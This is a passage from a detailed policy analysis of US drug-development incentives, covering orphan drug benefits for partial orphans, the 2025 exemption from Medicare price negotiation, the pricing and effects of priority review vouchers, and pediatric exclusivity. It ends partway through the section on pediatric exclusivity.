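According to Yin, companies would not have run any of the 39 trials of new research without the Act. He objects to subsidizing them because the drugs had large markets. But if those markets were not enough to make companies run the trials, the public may still have gained something for its money.

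Yin (2009), in *R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine*, later gave a lower estimate of relabeling. He attributes half of the research response to drugs for subgroups of common diseases and estimates that companies would have done 10 percent of that half anyway. That is 5 percent of the whole response, about half the share in the 2006 draft. He calls the inefficiency modest.

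Genetic tests have since made it much easier to find genuine subgroups. Kesselheim, Treasure and Joffe (2017), in *Biomarker-Defined Subsets of Common Diseases*, report a rise in orphan designations for subsets of common diseases defined by a biological marker, such as a mutation. For example, about 5 percent of non-small cell lung cancers have a rearrangement in the ALK gene. The paper lists three drugs for patients with these cancers, all with orphan designations.

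*What Is the Purpose of the Orphan Drug Act* (Herder 2017) notes a long-standing worry about "salami slicing" common diseases in this way. But the ALK subgroup is biologically real, and Penn LDI's *Orphan Drugs and Precision Cancer Medicine* notes that targeted cancer drugs, like drugs for rare diseases, may have small sales relative to their development costs.

### Starting with a rare disease

The FDA approved the cancer drugs Keytruda and Opdivo for a rare use shortly before a common one. According to KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs* (2025), the FDA approved Merck's Keytruda as an orphan drug for melanoma in September 2014, then approved it for non-small cell lung cancer 13 months later. It approved Bristol Myers Squibb's Opdivo as an orphan drug for melanoma in December 2014, then approved it for lung cancer in March 2015.

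Large trials usually take a year or more, so both companies must have been working on lung cancer before they won their melanoma approvals. That doesn't show they chose melanoma for the orphan benefits, because companies often test a cancer drug in several cancers at once, and the results for one may arrive first.

Still, companies have commercial reasons to start with a rare disease. Trials can be smaller because there are fewer patients to enroll, and a drug for a rare disease usually starts at a high price, which the company may be able to keep when the drug moves into a larger market. Kao-Ping Chua, a health services researcher at the University of Michigan, worries that companies may seek approval for a rare disease first even when they suspect the drug will work in a common one.

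Chua, Lauren Kimmel and Rena Conti used 2018 insurance claims for 12.8 million privately insured Americans under 65 to measure how spending on 15 top-selling partial orphans was split between rare and common diseases. Rare diseases accounted for 21 percent of the spending and common diseases for more than 70 percent, according to the University of Michigan's *Most dollars spent on top-selling “orphan drugs” don’t go to treat people*. Among the eight drugs first approved for a rare disease, about 40 percent of spending was for common diseases. Among the seven first approved for a common disease, only one dollar in twelve went to treat rare diseases. Rare diseases accounted for 0.6 percent of spending on Neulasta, a drug used alongside chemotherapy.

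A company can claim the tax credit only on trials for the rare disease, and orphan exclusivity blocks copies only for that disease. A drug could therefore earn nearly all its revenue from common diseases while every dollar of credit paid for rare-disease research, so these figures don't mean that 79 percent of the orphan subsidy was wasted. They suggest that the seven drugs that began with a common disease would have existed without orphan benefits. For the eight that began with a rare one, the prospect of a larger market may have helped fund the original research.

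### Adding rare diseases to a best-seller

Humira, an anti-inflammatory drug, became a best-seller as a treatment for common conditions such as arthritis, psoriasis and Crohn's disease. Its maker, AbbVie, also won approval for several rare ones, including uveitis (an inflammation of the eye), hidradenitis suppurativa (a painful skin disease), and childhood forms of arthritis and Crohn's disease.

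*High-expenditure Medicare drugs often qualified for Orphan Drug Act incentives* (US Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General, 2021) found that fewer than one in ten Medicare patients on Humira in 2018 received it for uveitis or hidradenitis suppurativa. Medicare mostly covers people aged 65 and over, so its records provide little information about the drug's use in children.

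The Orphan Drug Act itself gives a drug like Humira fairly limited benefits. The FDA waives the application fee, which was nearly $3 million in 2021, but that is tiny compared with Humira's sales. Exclusivity for uveitis doesn't stop a competitor from selling a copy for arthritis.

The federal 340B Drug Pricing Program also makes the designation more valuable. The program requires drug companies to sell at a discount to providers that serve many needy patients. If a drug has an orphan designation, the company doesn't have to give that discount to four kinds of hospital, including freestanding cancer hospitals and some rural ones, whatever disease the patient has.

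Humira cost up to $38,000 a year, and the HHS Office of Inspector General cites estimated discounts of 20 to 50 percent. At that price, the exemption could be worth $7,600 to $19,000 a year for each patient who gets the drug through one of these hospitals. A drug can qualify without being approved for a rare disease, as Eylea and Orencia did with only an orphan designation. The exemption is therefore worth more to a company that sells more of the drug for common diseases, even if it does no more research on rare ones.

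The inspector general reviewed 40 drugs, the 20 with the highest 2018 spending in each of Medicare's two main drug benefits. Twenty-two had at least one orphan designation, and 15 of those were also approved for a common disease. Ten of the 15 were approved for a common disease first. For 13 drugs, investigators could calculate what share of patients had rare diseases, and only the cancer drug Rituxan went mainly to such patients. About 5,000 Medicare patients received the drug sold as Prolia and Xgeva for its orphan uses, while more than 532,000 received it for osteoporosis and other common conditions.

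Some orphan drugs earn billions without treating any common disease. Seven of the 22 were approved only for rare diseases. One was Revlimid, which had nine orphan indications and US sales of $6.5 billion in 2018. Medicare spent $3.7 billion on it for about 35,000 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, or $106,000 per patient. A limit on benefits for partial orphans would not affect Revlimid.

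The FDA objected that the sample was not representative, and the inspector general agreed that the findings apply only to the sampled drugs. Fewer than 20 percent of all orphan drugs also have approval for a common disease. The review helps explain how best-selling drugs obtain orphan benefits, but it can't show how common the problem is.

### The case for testing old drugs

Patients can gain a great deal when a company tests an existing drug for a rare disease. Doctors already know much about the drug's safety, and a proper trial can show whether it works for that disease and at what dose. The HHS Office of Inspector General accepts that the Act may be working as Congress intended in such cases. The FDA argues that companies may not pay for these trials without the incentives.

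Chua also welcomes this kind of research, but he points out that finding a new use for an old drug costs less than bringing a new drug to market. He doubts that a new use should earn the same benefits as a drug that would not otherwise exist.

Whether a company would run such a trial without a subsidy depends on how many sales the new approval would bring. At $38,000 per patient per year, 1,000 additional patients would bring in $38 million annually before discounts and manufacturing costs, which may well cover the cost of the trial. But if doctors already prescribe the drug off-label to most of those patients, approval will add few sales. A subsidy for testing a best-seller may therefore be most likely to change the company's decision where off-label use is already widespread.

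### Proposals to limit the benefits

FDA regulations already restrict the artificial division of common diseases into rare ones. Since 2013, a company that wants orphan designation for a drug in only some patients with a common disease has had to show why the other patients should not take it. The reason must be a property of the drug, such as its toxicity or how it works. A drug that acts only on cancers with the ALK rearrangement can meet this test easily. A drug for late-stage Parkinson's disease would fail if patients at earlier stages could benefit just as much.

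The regulations took this form long after the period Yin studied, so his estimates are a poor guide to how often artificial subdivision happens today. The FDA also has to judge the company's explanation before the main trials are complete. And the rule doesn't address drugs that treat both a rare disease and a common one.

Yin proposes that companies pay a fee or repay their tax credit once off-label sales of an orphan drug reach a set level. He compares this to the co-payment that discourages people from overusing health insurance. A company whose drug never sold widely would keep the whole credit, so the proposal would do little harm to the projects that need help most. He concedes that it would discourage companies from looking for valuable new uses for their drugs.

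Off-label sales are hard to count, however. Medicare's pharmacy claims don't list a diagnosis, so the HHS Office of Inspector General had to search each patient's other medical claims for one. Even then, it could not use the diagnosis codes to separate small cell lung cancer, an orphan use of Keytruda and Opdivo, from the more common non-small cell lung cancer. A trigger based on total sales, like Japan's, would be much easier to administer. It would also recover money from drugs like Revlimid that sell very well for rare diseases alone.

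The University of Michigan article reports that Chua and his colleagues suggest reducing orphan benefits for partial orphans and ending the 340B exemption. Chua acknowledges that either change could reduce investment in rare diseases. The case for ending the exemption is stronger, because the exemption rewards sales for common diseases and a company can get it without completing a trial. Cutting the tax credit for partial orphans would be riskier, since the credit pays for research on the rare disease.

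### The 2025 exemption from price negotiation

In July 2025, Congress made orphan status more valuable to the makers of some of the best-selling drugs. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 had required Medicare to negotiate prices for some high-spending drugs that face no competition from copies. Small-molecule drugs, which chemists can synthesize, become eligible for negotiation seven years after approval, and biologics, which come from living cells, after eleven. The 2022 law exempted orphan drugs only if they were designated for a single rare disease and approved for nothing else.

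That exemption discouraged companies from studying a second rare disease, because a second designation would end it. The new law extended the exemption to drugs for any number of rare diseases, as Jones Day's *Congress Expands Orphan Drug Exemptions From Medicare Price Negotiations* explains. It also moved the start of the seven- or eleven-year waiting period for orphan drugs from their first approval of any kind to their first approval for a common disease. Both changes apply to negotiated prices that take effect from 2028.

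The table uses KFF's analysis to show the expected effect on six cancer drugs.

| Drug | First orphan approval | First common approval | Earliest selection for negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keytruda | September 2014 | October 2015 | 2027 instead of 2026 |
| Opdivo | December 2014 | March 2015 | 2027 instead of 2026 |
| Yervoy | March 2011 | April 2018 | 2030 instead of 2026 |
| Darzalex, Jakafi, Venclexta | Before the 2025 law | None | Exempt unless they win a common approval |

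Medicare selects drugs once a year, so the three months between Opdivo's approvals delay its selection by a full year. The delays are valuable because the drugs sell so well. Medicare and its patients spent $5.6 billion on Keytruda in 2023. The drug's worldwide sales reached $29.5 billion in 2024, according to *No Big Blockbuster Bailouts Act* (2025), a summary by Senator Peter Welch's office of a bill that three Democratic senators introduced in response to the exemption.

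The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) first estimated that the changes would cost Medicare $4.9 billion between 2025 and 2034. In October 2025 it raised the estimate to $8.8 billion, after including Keytruda, Opdivo and Darzalex. Fierce Healthcare's *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B* gives CBO's range as $6.7 billion to $10.9 billion, depending on how Medicare treats different formulations of those three drugs. The $8.8 billion is about 9% of the $98.5 billion that CBO had expected price negotiation to save over ten years.

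Patients also pay more when Medicare pays more. KFF calculates that a 22 percent discount on Keytruda, the average discount in the first round of negotiations, would cut a patient's share of the cost by about $3,300 a year. Many patients have other insurance that covers some or all of that share.

Protecting drugs already on the market cannot prompt research that has already been done. Merck won its melanoma approval for Keytruda almost eleven years before Congress passed the new law. The law may still encourage companies to test existing drugs for more rare diseases, and the prospect of selling at full price for longer may attract investment in new drugs. The industry group PhRMA defends such policies by arguing that more than 90 percent of rare diseases have no approved treatment. But BioCentury's *Pitched as savior for small biotechs, Orphan Cures Act boosts big pharmas* (2025) notes that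 supporters presented the change as help for patients with very rare diseases, and it ended up protecting blockbusters too.

Congress could have removed the penalty for a second rare disease without changing when the waiting period starts. The later start rewards companies for winning approval for a rare disease before a common one. It also gives the maker of a drug with only orphan approvals a reason not to seek approval for a common disease. Doctors can still prescribe the drug off-label for the common disease, without the evidence that a formal application would require.

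Medicare proposed rules in June 2026 to prevent some gaming of the waiting period's start date. The period would begin with the first approval for a common disease, even if the company later withdrew that approval, or with the loss of the orphan designation if that came sooner. Brookings (2026), a letter from health policy experts, supports the proposal because it would leave companies less room to prolong the exemption. The rules would not affect companies that never seek approval for a common disease. The letter also notes that Medicare's cost projections leave out any additional cost from companies changing their behavior in response to the exemption.

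The first data on that behavior are hard to interpret. In *Early Patterns in Second Orphan Drug Designations*, Patterson, McKeefer and Finegold counted 27 orphan drugs that received a second active designation in the six months after the law passed. Fifteen of these designations were for rare cancers, and at least 12 were for conditions that affect fewer than 50,000 Americans. The researchers work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry-funded research group. They did not report how many drugs received second designations in an earlier period, so the 27 could be an increase or the usual number. Some companies had probably begun preparing their applications before the law passed, and a designation does not commit a company to running a trial.

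## Priority review vouchers for tropical and rare childhood diseases

The orphan tax credit does little for tropical disease drugs, because they bring in so little revenue. Since 2007, a company that wins FDA approval for such a drug has been able to earn a priority review voucher, which entitles a later drug for any disease to a faster review. The company can also sell the voucher to another company that expects a best-seller. The voucher is a pull incentive whose value doesn't depend on sales of the tropical drug.

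### How the voucher works

Ridley, Grabowski and Moe proposed priority review vouchers in *Developing Drugs For Developing Countries* (2006). They pointed out that the FDA had given only standard review to 15 of the 29 drugs launched in the 1990s that reached $1 billion in sales by their fifth year. The maker of such a drug would pay a lot to start selling it sooner, and that payment could reward research on diseases like sleeping sickness. They estimated that a faster review would cost the FDA about $1 million more, which the voucher's user could cover with a fee.

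Their proposal had stricter conditions than the law that followed. It required the new treatment to be clinically superior to existing ones, and the developer to give up its patent rights and find at least one manufacturer. It accepted approval by either the FDA or the European regulator. Congress required FDA approval and left out the conditions on patents and manufacturing, though those conditions might have made the drugs cheaper and easier to get.

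Congress extended vouchers to rare childhood diseases in 2012. In 2016 it added medical countermeasures, which are drugs and vaccines against threats such as smallpox and nerve agents. The Government Accountability Office's *Drug Development* (2020) explains the rules. A company requests a voucher when it applies for approval of its drug. The drug must itself merit priority review and generally must not contain an active ingredient the FDA has approved before. If the drug qualifies, the FDA awards the voucher when it approves the drug.

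The company can keep the voucher or sell it, and a buyer can resell it. Whoever uses it must give the FDA 90 days' notice and pay an extra fee, which was about $2.5 million in 2019. The FDA then gives the later drug priority review, with a target of six months instead of ten.

Vouchers need no money from Congress. Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018), in *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development for tropical diseases?*, suggest that this explains the vouchers' popularity with legislators. But insurers and patients start paying sooner for the drug that gets the faster review, and FDA staff have to hurry a review that they don't consider urgent. The agency told GAO that the voucher fee doesn't solve the staffing problem, because it can't tell in advance which specialists it will need. The overall burden is small, since vouchers accounted for less than 1 percent of FDA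 reviews each year from 2011 to 2018.

### What four months are worth

Ridley and his co-authors estimated that a voucher would be worth $322 million to the maker of a drug in the top tenth by sales. They assumed that the drug's future profits had a present value of $2.92 billion, that investors wanted a return of 11 percent a year, and that a voucher would cut the review from about 18 months to 6. Receiving those profits one year earlier is worth roughly 11 percent of their present value. The FDA's targets for standard and priority review now differ by four months, for which the same calculation gives about $103 million.

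A company that expects $1.5 billion in yearly sales would sell $500 million in four months. Suppose it keeps half of its revenue as profit and sells at that level for ten years before losing the market to copies. The company would make $250 million of profit in four months, but the voucher may be worth less, depending on when the copies arrive.

If the drug's protection lasts ten years from approval, getting approval four months earlier also ends the protection four months earlier, so the company earns the same total profit, only sooner. At a discount rate of 11 percent, ten years of profit are worth about $4.7 billion at launch, and getting them four months sooner is worth about $160 million. If the protection instead ends on a fixed date, the company also gains four extra months of sales. Those months come at the end of the ten years, so their $250 million of profit is worth only about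 $85 million at launch, which brings the voucher's total value to about $245 million.

The buyer should also allow for the chance that the FDA rejects the drug, because a voucher speeds up the agency's decision without making approval more likely. With an 80 percent chance of approval, the two values fall to about $130 million and $195 million. Sales usually take a few years to build up, which lowers both values further.

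Competition between companies can further increase a voucher's value. Jonathan Ross Goodman, whose company Knight sold an early voucher, explained in RAPS's *Gilead Makes Record Setting Purchase* that a buyer might be trying to catch up with a rival. A company in the lead might also buy a voucher to keep it from the rival. Duke University's web page on the program, which Ridley maintains, lists this competitive effect alongside earlier income and longer exclusivity.

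The cost to the public also depends on when generic copies arrive. Ridley and his co-authors assumed that for most drugs, earlier approval would mean earlier patent expiry, so patients would get both the brand-name drug and its generic copies sooner. Olliaro and Torreele (2024), in *The priority review voucher*, object that insurers and patients pay monopoly prices for longer. Each side is right about some drugs, because whether the monopoly ends earlier depends on which patent or exclusivity period expires last.

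### Why more vouchers lower the price

Companies don't have to disclose what they pay for vouchers, but many do. In the table below, the prices up to 2019 come from GAO, and the later ones come from press reports of company announcements.

| Sale | Drug that earned the voucher | Disease | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Vimizim | Morquio A syndrome | $67.5m |
| November 2014 | Miltefosine (Impavido) | Leishmaniasis | $125m |
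| May 2015 | Cholbam | Bile acid disorders | $245m |
| August 2015 | Unituxin | Neuroblastoma | $350m |
| June 2016 | Vaxchora | Cholera | $290m |
| First half of 2017 | Deflazacort (Emflaza) | Duchenne muscular dystrophy | $130m |
| June 2018 | Crysvita | X-linked hypophosphatemia | $80.6m |
| November 2018 | TPOXX | Smallpox | $80m |
| 2025 | Vimkunya | Chikungunya | $160m |
| 2025, disclosed January 2026 | Modeyso | Brain cancer | $200m |
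| February 2026 | Zycubo | Menkes disease | $205m |
| April 2026 | Kresladi | Leukocyte adhesion deficiency | $180m |
| June 2026 | Avlayah | Hunter syndrome | $195m |

Only a few drugs each year are good candidates for a voucher. The drug has to be close to its FDA application, likely to sell very well, and not important enough medically to get priority review on its own. Suppose five companies have such drugs, and a voucher would be worth $350 million, $250 million, $180 million, $130 million and $90 million to them. If only one voucher is for sale, the company that values it most has to outbid the next, so the price will be at least $250 million. If four are for sale, one has to go to the company that will pay no more than $130 million, and the other buyers won't pay much more than that because they can go to another seller.

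The extra vouchers therefore reduce what every developer receives and leave more of the benefit with buyers. A company that values a voucher at $350 million and pays $130 million for it gains $220 million that does not reward research on a neglected disease.

Actual prices have roughly followed this pattern. *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (Ridley 2017) reports that companies had sold four of the ten vouchers awarded by June 2016, for an average of about $200 million. The FDA then began awarding them faster, with eight in the 2018 fiscal year, mostly for childhood diseases. Disclosed prices from February 2017 to September 2019 were all between $80 million and $130 million.

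Expanding vouchers to new diseases can therefore weaken the incentive for the original ones. One researcher told GAO that Congress should let the childhood and countermeasure programs expire, partly because the remaining vouchers would sell for more. In *European priority review vouchers for neglected disease product development*, Ridley, Lasanta and Storer Jones (2024) estimate that a similar European voucher would have a median value of about €100 million. They also warn that awarding many vouchers would reduce that value.

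Voucher prices rose again after the childhood program lapsed in December 2024. Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval* attributes the increase to worries that the program would end for good, and says vouchers usually sold for around $100 million before then. Jazz Pharmaceuticals sold its Modeyso voucher for $200 million, the highest price in almost a decade, according to BioSpace's *Jazz sells priority review voucher for $200M as program's renewal languishes in Senate*.

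Prices have hardly fallen since Congress renewed the program in February 2026, which suggests that scarcity isn't the whole explanation. BioCentury's *PRVs still pricey despite renewal* (2026) noted in April that the going rate was still above $150 million, and ChemDiv's *FDA Priority Review Voucher* (2026) reports that Denali Therapeutics sold a voucher for $195 million in June. The renewal may take time to lower prices, because it adds vouchers only as the FDA approves more drugs. Buyers may also have more potential best-sellers to hurry to market than they did in 2018.

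### Vouchers for drugs already in use abroad

The FDA checks whether a drug's active ingredient is new to the agency but, according to GAO, not whether it is already used in other countries. An old foreign drug can also easily qualify as a major improvement if the United States has no approved treatment for the disease. Several companies have earned vouchers this way, for research that someone had finished years earlier.

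Novartis earned the first voucher in April 2009, when the FDA approved its malaria drug Coartem. Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim (2026), in *Priority without progress*, report that the World Health Organization (WHO) had already listed the drug as an essential medicine in 2002. In 2004 WHO prequalified it, which most major global health agencies require before they will buy a medicine.

Goh and her co-authors name Novartis as Coartem's originator but don't say how much of the research it paid for. Whoever funded the research did so before Congress created the voucher in 2007. Novartis used its voucher in 2011 on an application to sell its drug Ilaris for gouty arthritis, so there is no sale price. Coartem's approval gave American patients a malaria treatment that patients in countries with malaria had been able to get for years.

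Public money helped develop miltefosine, a treatment for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis. Scientists first studied the compound as a cancer drug in the 1980s. In 1995 a research program sponsored by WHO partnered with the company Asta Medica to develop it for leishmaniasis. Trials began in 1996, and India approved the drug in 2002. Paladin Labs bought it in 2008 for $8.5 million and applied to the FDA in 2013, relying on existing studies. Knight Therapeutics, a company spun out of Paladin, had taken over the drug by 2014, when the FDA awarded Knight a priority review voucher. Knight sold the voucher to Gilead for $125 million, nearly 15 times what Paladin had paid for the drug.

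The sale doesn't appear to have helped patients. Goh and her co-authors found that the drug was still often in short supply, and that its registration had reportedly lapsed in parts of Africa and Latin America because the manufacturer was reluctant to register it. National programs in Asia faced minimum orders of up to 200,000 capsules. A full course costs about $1.33 in Pakistan and $48,000 at the average US wholesale price.

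Goodman said he hoped a high price for Knight's voucher would encourage others to invest in research on neglected tropical diseases. This argument has some merit, because a reward that nobody has collected may not persuade investors. The nonprofit developer of moxidectin, a drug for river blindness, has said investors' doubts eased only after the first two voucher sales. But Congress could have shown that vouchers were valuable by awarding them for new research.

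The FDA approved deflazacort in February 2017 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that begins in childhood. The drug was already used abroad, but its US sponsor, Marathon Pharmaceuticals, still received a voucher. ViiV Healthcare bought the voucher for $130 million and used it that June to speed up review of an HIV drug.

GAO's account doesn't cover who paid for the original research on deflazacort or what US patients paid for the drug. Neither affected whether Marathon got the voucher. The FDA may revoke a childhood disease voucher if the company doesn't put its drug on the US market within a year. This rule gives families some assurance that the drug will be available, but it doesn't require the company to charge a price they can afford.

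Even for patients in the United States, approval may not improve access much. About 300,000 people there have Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. The FDA approved benznidazole for it in 2017, 46 years after Roche introduced the drug elsewhere. Goh and her co-authors cite research that found the number of people getting benznidazole then rose from fewer than five a month to 13 a month. They blame the low uptake on complicated ordering, high costs for uninsured patients and an approval that covered only children.

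### The requirement of new clinical studies

In January 2017 Ridley suggested that Congress require new research for drugs already available abroad. Later that year Congress adopted a version of this for tropical vouchers. A company must now submit at least one new clinical study that it ran or sponsored and that is essential to the approval. Studies that only measure how much of a drug reaches the bloodstream don't count. The company must also attest that it did not use the study to seek approval in India, Brazil, Thailand or certain other countries before September 27, 2007, the day the voucher program became law.

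Miltefosine would probably have failed this test, since India had approved it in 2002 and the FDA application relied on existing studies. But an old drug can earn a voucher if its sponsor runs a new study. Novartis received one in 2019 for triclabendazole, a treatment for liver fluke that doctors had used in people since 1986. Bayer received one for nifurtimox, a Chagas drug from the 1970s that the FDA approved for children in 2020. A new trial in children can be very useful, but the reward is the same whether it costs $5 million or $200 million.

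The rule can stop a company from collecting a voucher for old data, but a company could still collect one for a trial it was going to run anyway. GAO mentions the requirement only for tropical vouchers, so it would not have affected deflazacort.

Some of the people GAO interviewed wanted to go further and reserve vouchers for drugs that are new to the world market. One company objected that this would encourage developers to wait for FDA approval before applying in the countries that need a tropical drug most. Excluding only drugs with a long history of use abroad, as Goh and her co-authors suggest, would largely avoid this problem, because a developer would have a few years to win approval in those countries first without losing the voucher.

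Ridley also wants companies to submit a plan for getting the drug to patients. Three groups told GAO that the FDA might lack the resources or authority to enforce such a plan. Goh and her co-authors would prefer to repeal the tropical program. If Congress keeps it, they propose tying the voucher to affordable prices and registration in countries where the disease is common.

### Whether vouchers led to more research

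A voucher gives the strongest incentive to a company that has nearly finished developing a drug. The table shows how much a $150 million voucher would add to the expected income of three hypothetical projects.

| Project | Cost still to come | Chance of approval | Expected income from the voucher |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug entering human trials | $200m | 20% | $30m |
| Drug ready for its final trial | $60m | 50% | $75m |
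| Drug already approved abroad | $10m | 90% | $135m |

The voucher more than pays for the project if the drug is already approved abroad, but it covers less than a sixth of the new drug's cost. The new drug may also take nine years to reach approval, and at a discount rate of 11 percent, $30 million in nine years is worth only about $12 million today. On these numbers, vouchers are likely to encourage companies to submit finished drugs and to help some promising drugs through later trials, but unlikely to lead to many new projects.

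The evidence on childhood diseases mostly fits this prediction. *Impact Of The Priority Review Voucher Program On Drug Development For Rare Pediatric Diseases* (Hwang, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) compared drugs for rare childhood diseases with drugs for rare adult diseases, which can't earn these vouchers. The program made no detectable difference to the rate at which new childhood drugs started or completed clinical testing. But after the program began, childhood drugs became significantly more likely to progress from phase 1 to phase 2.

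Childhood drugs also moved faster in general. According to figures from the study quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, 68 percent advanced from phase 1 within three years, compared with 51 percent of the adult drugs. From phase 2, the figures were 36 and 27 percent, with wide, overlapping confidence intervals. The change over time is stronger evidence for the voucher than these differences, because childhood drugs might have moved faster anyway. The study also covered less than six years of the program. A company may need several years of laboratory work before it can start a trial, so the study can't rule out a slow increase in new projects.

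GAO searched for research on all three voucher programs and found only three studies that drew conclusions about their effect. Only the study by Hwang and colleagues found any positive result. For tropical diseases, GAO cites Jain and colleagues (2017), who found no increase in drugs starting clinical testing. Tropical disease drugs fell slightly as a share of all drugs in development after the voucher began. Sinha and colleagues (2018) found that 25 of 26 medical countermeasures in trials already had direct or indirect public support.

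The companies GAO interviewed were more positive. All seven said vouchers had affected their drug development decisions, and one called its voucher pivotal. GAO warns that their answers may not be typical, and the companies had a financial interest in keeping the programs. Even so, six said the voucher was only one of several factors. One researcher told GAO that many companies had won childhood disease vouchers for drugs they would have produced anyway.

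The best evidence that tropical vouchers worked comes from Kerr and his co-authors, FDA staff writing in a personal capacity, who counted development programs from the laboratory stage onwards. For tropical diseases with at least 10 million cases a year, companies started an average of 21 programs a year from 2000 to 2006 and 53 a year from 2007 to 2016. For less common tropical diseases, the average rose from 2 to 12.

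Development of drugs for other infectious diseases also increased after 2007, so the voucher can't account for all of this growth. A statistical comparison with those drugs still suggested a positive effect, mainly for the less common tropical diseases, but the study reports some uncertainty about the model. The number of new programs jumped in 2009, when the FDA awarded the first voucher, and again in 2016, after several vouchers had sold at high prices. It also jumped in 2013, but the study identified no voucher-related reason.

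This result is compatible with that of Jain and colleagues, who counted only drugs entering human trials. Vouchers may have encouraged companies to start laboratory projects that never got that far. Of the 523 tropical programs begun since 2007, 85 percent had failed or were still in laboratory and animal testing. Such projects can still produce useful knowledge, but patients have not yet benefited much from them.

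Two later reviews of tropical vouchers are more critical. Olliaro and Torreele judge that four of the 14 tropical vouchers rewarded no innovation, because the drugs had long been on sale abroad. They quote a review by the research group Rethink Priorities, which judged the evidence inconclusive but said it leaned toward a weak effect or none. Goh and her co-authors examined the same 14 vouchers and found that five had gone to drugs that had been used in affected countries for more than a decade. Their study describes what happened after each award, so it can't show how many projects companies started because of the voucher and later abandoned.

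The 14 awards also include successes. Johnson & Johnson's Janssen developed bedaquiline with the nonprofit TB Alliance, and about 800,000 courses of the drug have been provided to treat drug-resistant tuberculosis. But public and charitable funders helped pay for the drug, and Olliaro and Torreele cite an argument that the voucher more than repaid the company's own investment.

Newer work suggests that drugs for rare childhood diseases may not need vouchers. *Drugs in rare pediatric disease priority review voucher program have similar revenue to brand drugs* (Craven, 2024) reports on a study by Liu and colleagues of 36 drugs that won vouchers between 2017 and 2023. Their median price was $788,705 a year, and the 19 drugs with sales figures for their third year on the market averaged $850 million in worldwide revenue that year. A $100 million voucher would be a minor addition for a drug earning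 that much.

Averages don't show how poorly some drugs sell, and the study includes only drugs that succeeded. Investors must decide years earlier, before they know whether a drug will work. Liu suggests limiting vouchers to diseases so rare that no drug could earn a reasonable return, or linking the reward to the drug's early sales. The second option resembles proposals to recover orphan tax credits from best-sellers. The voucher would still insure a company against its drug turning out to have a tiny market.

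Supporters of the childhood program usually point to the number of awards. The National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), which represents patients, counted 53 vouchers for 39 diseases by April 2024. Only three of those diseases had an FDA-approved treatment before the program began (NORD, 2024). NORD's count has since reached 63 vouchers for 47 diseases.

These numbers show that the FDA has approved many drugs for children who previously had none, but not how many of the 63 approvals in NORD's count would have happened without vouchers. BioMarin won the first childhood voucher in February 2014, less than two years after Congress created the program, so it must have begun its research on Vimizim before the program existed. High prices and better genetics also encouraged research on rare diseases during this period.

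### The lapse and the 2026 renewal

The tropical program is permanent, but Congress created the childhood program for a limited time and has had to renew it repeatedly. It let the program lapse in December 2024. FDA Law Blog's *Can the Tropical PRV Have Its Moment Again* (2025) explains that the FDA could still award vouchers for drugs it had designated as rare childhood disease treatments before December 20, 2024, if it approved them by September 30, 2026. The countermeasure program had already ended in October 2023.

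Congress renewed the childhood program in February 2026, through September 2029. Drugs take an average of nine years to go from first human trial to approval, according to Grabowski, so a drug that entered trials in early 2026 would reach the market around 2035. Its developer has to guess whether Congress will renew the program again and what a voucher will sell for by then. A company with a drug in its final trial can be much more confident of receiving a voucher. Short renewals therefore favor drugs that are nearly finished, which are probably the ones most likely to be completed without a voucher.

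The law also requires an evaluation of the program. The evaluation could use the lapse to estimate how much research vouchers add, which would be more informative than another count of awards and sale prices. For about 14 months, a company starting work on a rare childhood disease had no assurance of a voucher, while nothing changed for rare adult diseases. If vouchers matter, companies should have started fewer childhood projects relative to adult ones during that period, or moved fewer from phase 1 to phase 2. The effect might be small even if vouchers matter, because many companies probably expected Congress to renew the program as it had before.

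The FDA commissioner introduced a separate kind of voucher in 2025, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. A company can use it only to speed up review of its own drug, so a small developer can't sell one to pay for research. The two kinds might compete, since a company with a commissioner's voucher has no reason to buy a transferable one for the same drug. But Fierce Pharma's *JPM26* (2026) reports that the price of transferable vouchers kept climbing after the new program began.

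## Six more months of exclusivity for testing drugs in children

Vouchers for rare childhood diseases reward new drugs, but children often take drugs that companies developed and tested for adults. Doctors prescribe these drugs off-label and may have to guess the dose. Historically, only about a quarter of drugs on the US market had enough data to support instructions for use in children. In 1994 the FDA encouraged companies to collect more data, but they started very few new studies. In 1997 Congress created pediatric exclusivity, which gives a company six more months of protection from generic competition if it tests its drug in children as the FDA asks.

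### How a company earns the six months

The FDA first sends the company a written request that describes the studies it wants and sets a deadline. It can send one before or after approving the drug, if it thinks the information may benefit children's health. The FDA's *Qualifying for Pediatric Exclusivity Under Section 505A* explains that the company may decline. A company that accepts must follow the terms closely, and it earns no extra exclusivity if it runs different studies without getting the request amended. A review of published research doesn't qualify either.

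The company earns the six months by completing the studies, even if they show that the drug doesn't work in children or the FDA doesn't approve it for them. Pediatric exclusivity is still a pull incentive, but the FDA grants it in return for information about the drug.

The six months cover every use of the drug and every product the company sells with the same active ingredient. If a company sells the drug as a tablet, a skin cream and eye drops but tests only the tablet, it can gain six months on all three. Unlike orphan exclusivity, pediatric exclusivity begins only when the drug's existing protection ends.

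A drug with no protection left generally can't earn the reward, because there is nothing to extend. The Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act of 2002 therefore required the government to pay universities, hospitals and other research groups to study such drugs under contract.

### Why the reward follows adult sales

If a drug sells $1 billion a year, nearly all of it to adults, six more months of exclusivity bring in another $500 million. Li, Eisenstein and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*, assume that discounts take 10 percent of sales, that making and selling the drug costs half of the rest, and that the company pays 30 percent tax on what remains. The company would then keep $157.5 million of the extra $500 million. The median cost of the trials for one written request in their study was about $12 million, or $8.4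 million after tax. The table applies the same assumptions to drugs with lower sales, without adjusting for the delay before the extra sales arrive.

| Yearly sales | After-tax profit from six more months | After-tax cost of $12m in trials | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $157.5m | $8.4m | $149.1m |
| $180m | $28.4m | $8.4m | $20.0m |
| $50m | $7.9m | $8.4m | −$0.5m |

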